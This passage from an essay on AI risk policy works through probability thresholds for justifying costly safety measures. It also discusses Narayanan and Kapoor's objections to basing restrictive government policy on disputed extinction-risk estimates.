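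The simple rule assumes the measure would prevent the loss completely. If it removes only a fraction r of the risk, the threshold becomes C/(rL). The sceptics should still support the $5 billion measure if it removes half the risk, because the threshold rises only to 0.1%. If it removes only a third, the threshold is 0.15% and they should oppose it. So two groups that seemed to agree may disagree again once they discuss how well the measure works. If a measure increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, no probability is high enough to justify it.

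The rule also needs the probability of the loss if nobody takes the measure, and published estimates rarely give that. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used asteroids to illustrate the problem. If people were certain to divert any dangerous asteroid, the probability of a catastrophic impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to divert it. Estimates of AI risk are ambiguous in the same way, because they may or may not already assume that people will take precautions. Some concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration lowered their estimates because policymakers had begun to pay attention. Those lower estimates are not a reason for policymakers to stop, because they depend on that attention.

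People may also disagree about L. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people assign extinction an almost unlimited loss, because it would prevent all the lives that might follow. If L is a thousand times larger, the threshold is a thousand times lower, and if L is infinite, any measure with the slightest chance of helping is worth any finite cost. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite punishment outweighs anything one gives up by believing. Governments don't reason this way about other dangers. The two sides would therefore have to agree on a limit for L before they could use the threshold to settle their disagreement.

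### Whether a government may act on a disputed estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing restrictive policies on these estimates. They hold that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government must be able to explain its reasons to the people its policies harm, especially when some are harmed much more than others. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would harm companies and individuals who benefit from open models. Those people do not have to accept a forecaster's belief that the risk is 10% as a reason for the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using such forecasts in their own decisions.

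They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The threshold for such a policy is zero or lower because its other benefits already outweigh its harms. For example, better computer security at AI companies might pay for itself by preventing ordinary theft, so both groups could support it without discussing extinction.

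A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase the risk. The reader accepted that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they should also do some good if it is high.

Thresholds make this reply more precise. Assuming the $5 billion measure would work, a government that rejects it because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 0.05%. The government may never have stated that estimate, but its decision depends on it, and people who put the risk at 0.12% or 20% can reasonably reject the estimate. Declining to act also exposes people to a danger they never agreed to, just as a ban imposes costs on people without their agreement.

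This doesn't fully answer the legitimacy objection. Many people think a state needs a better reason to forbid something than to leave it alone, whatever the probability. But the objection has much less force when a measure is worthwhile even at the lowest estimate that any reasonable person defends, because the government can then justify it to sceptics using their own number. It can't do that for a measure that is worthwhile only if the probability is at least 5%, so it would have to defend a particular estimate to the people who would pay for it.
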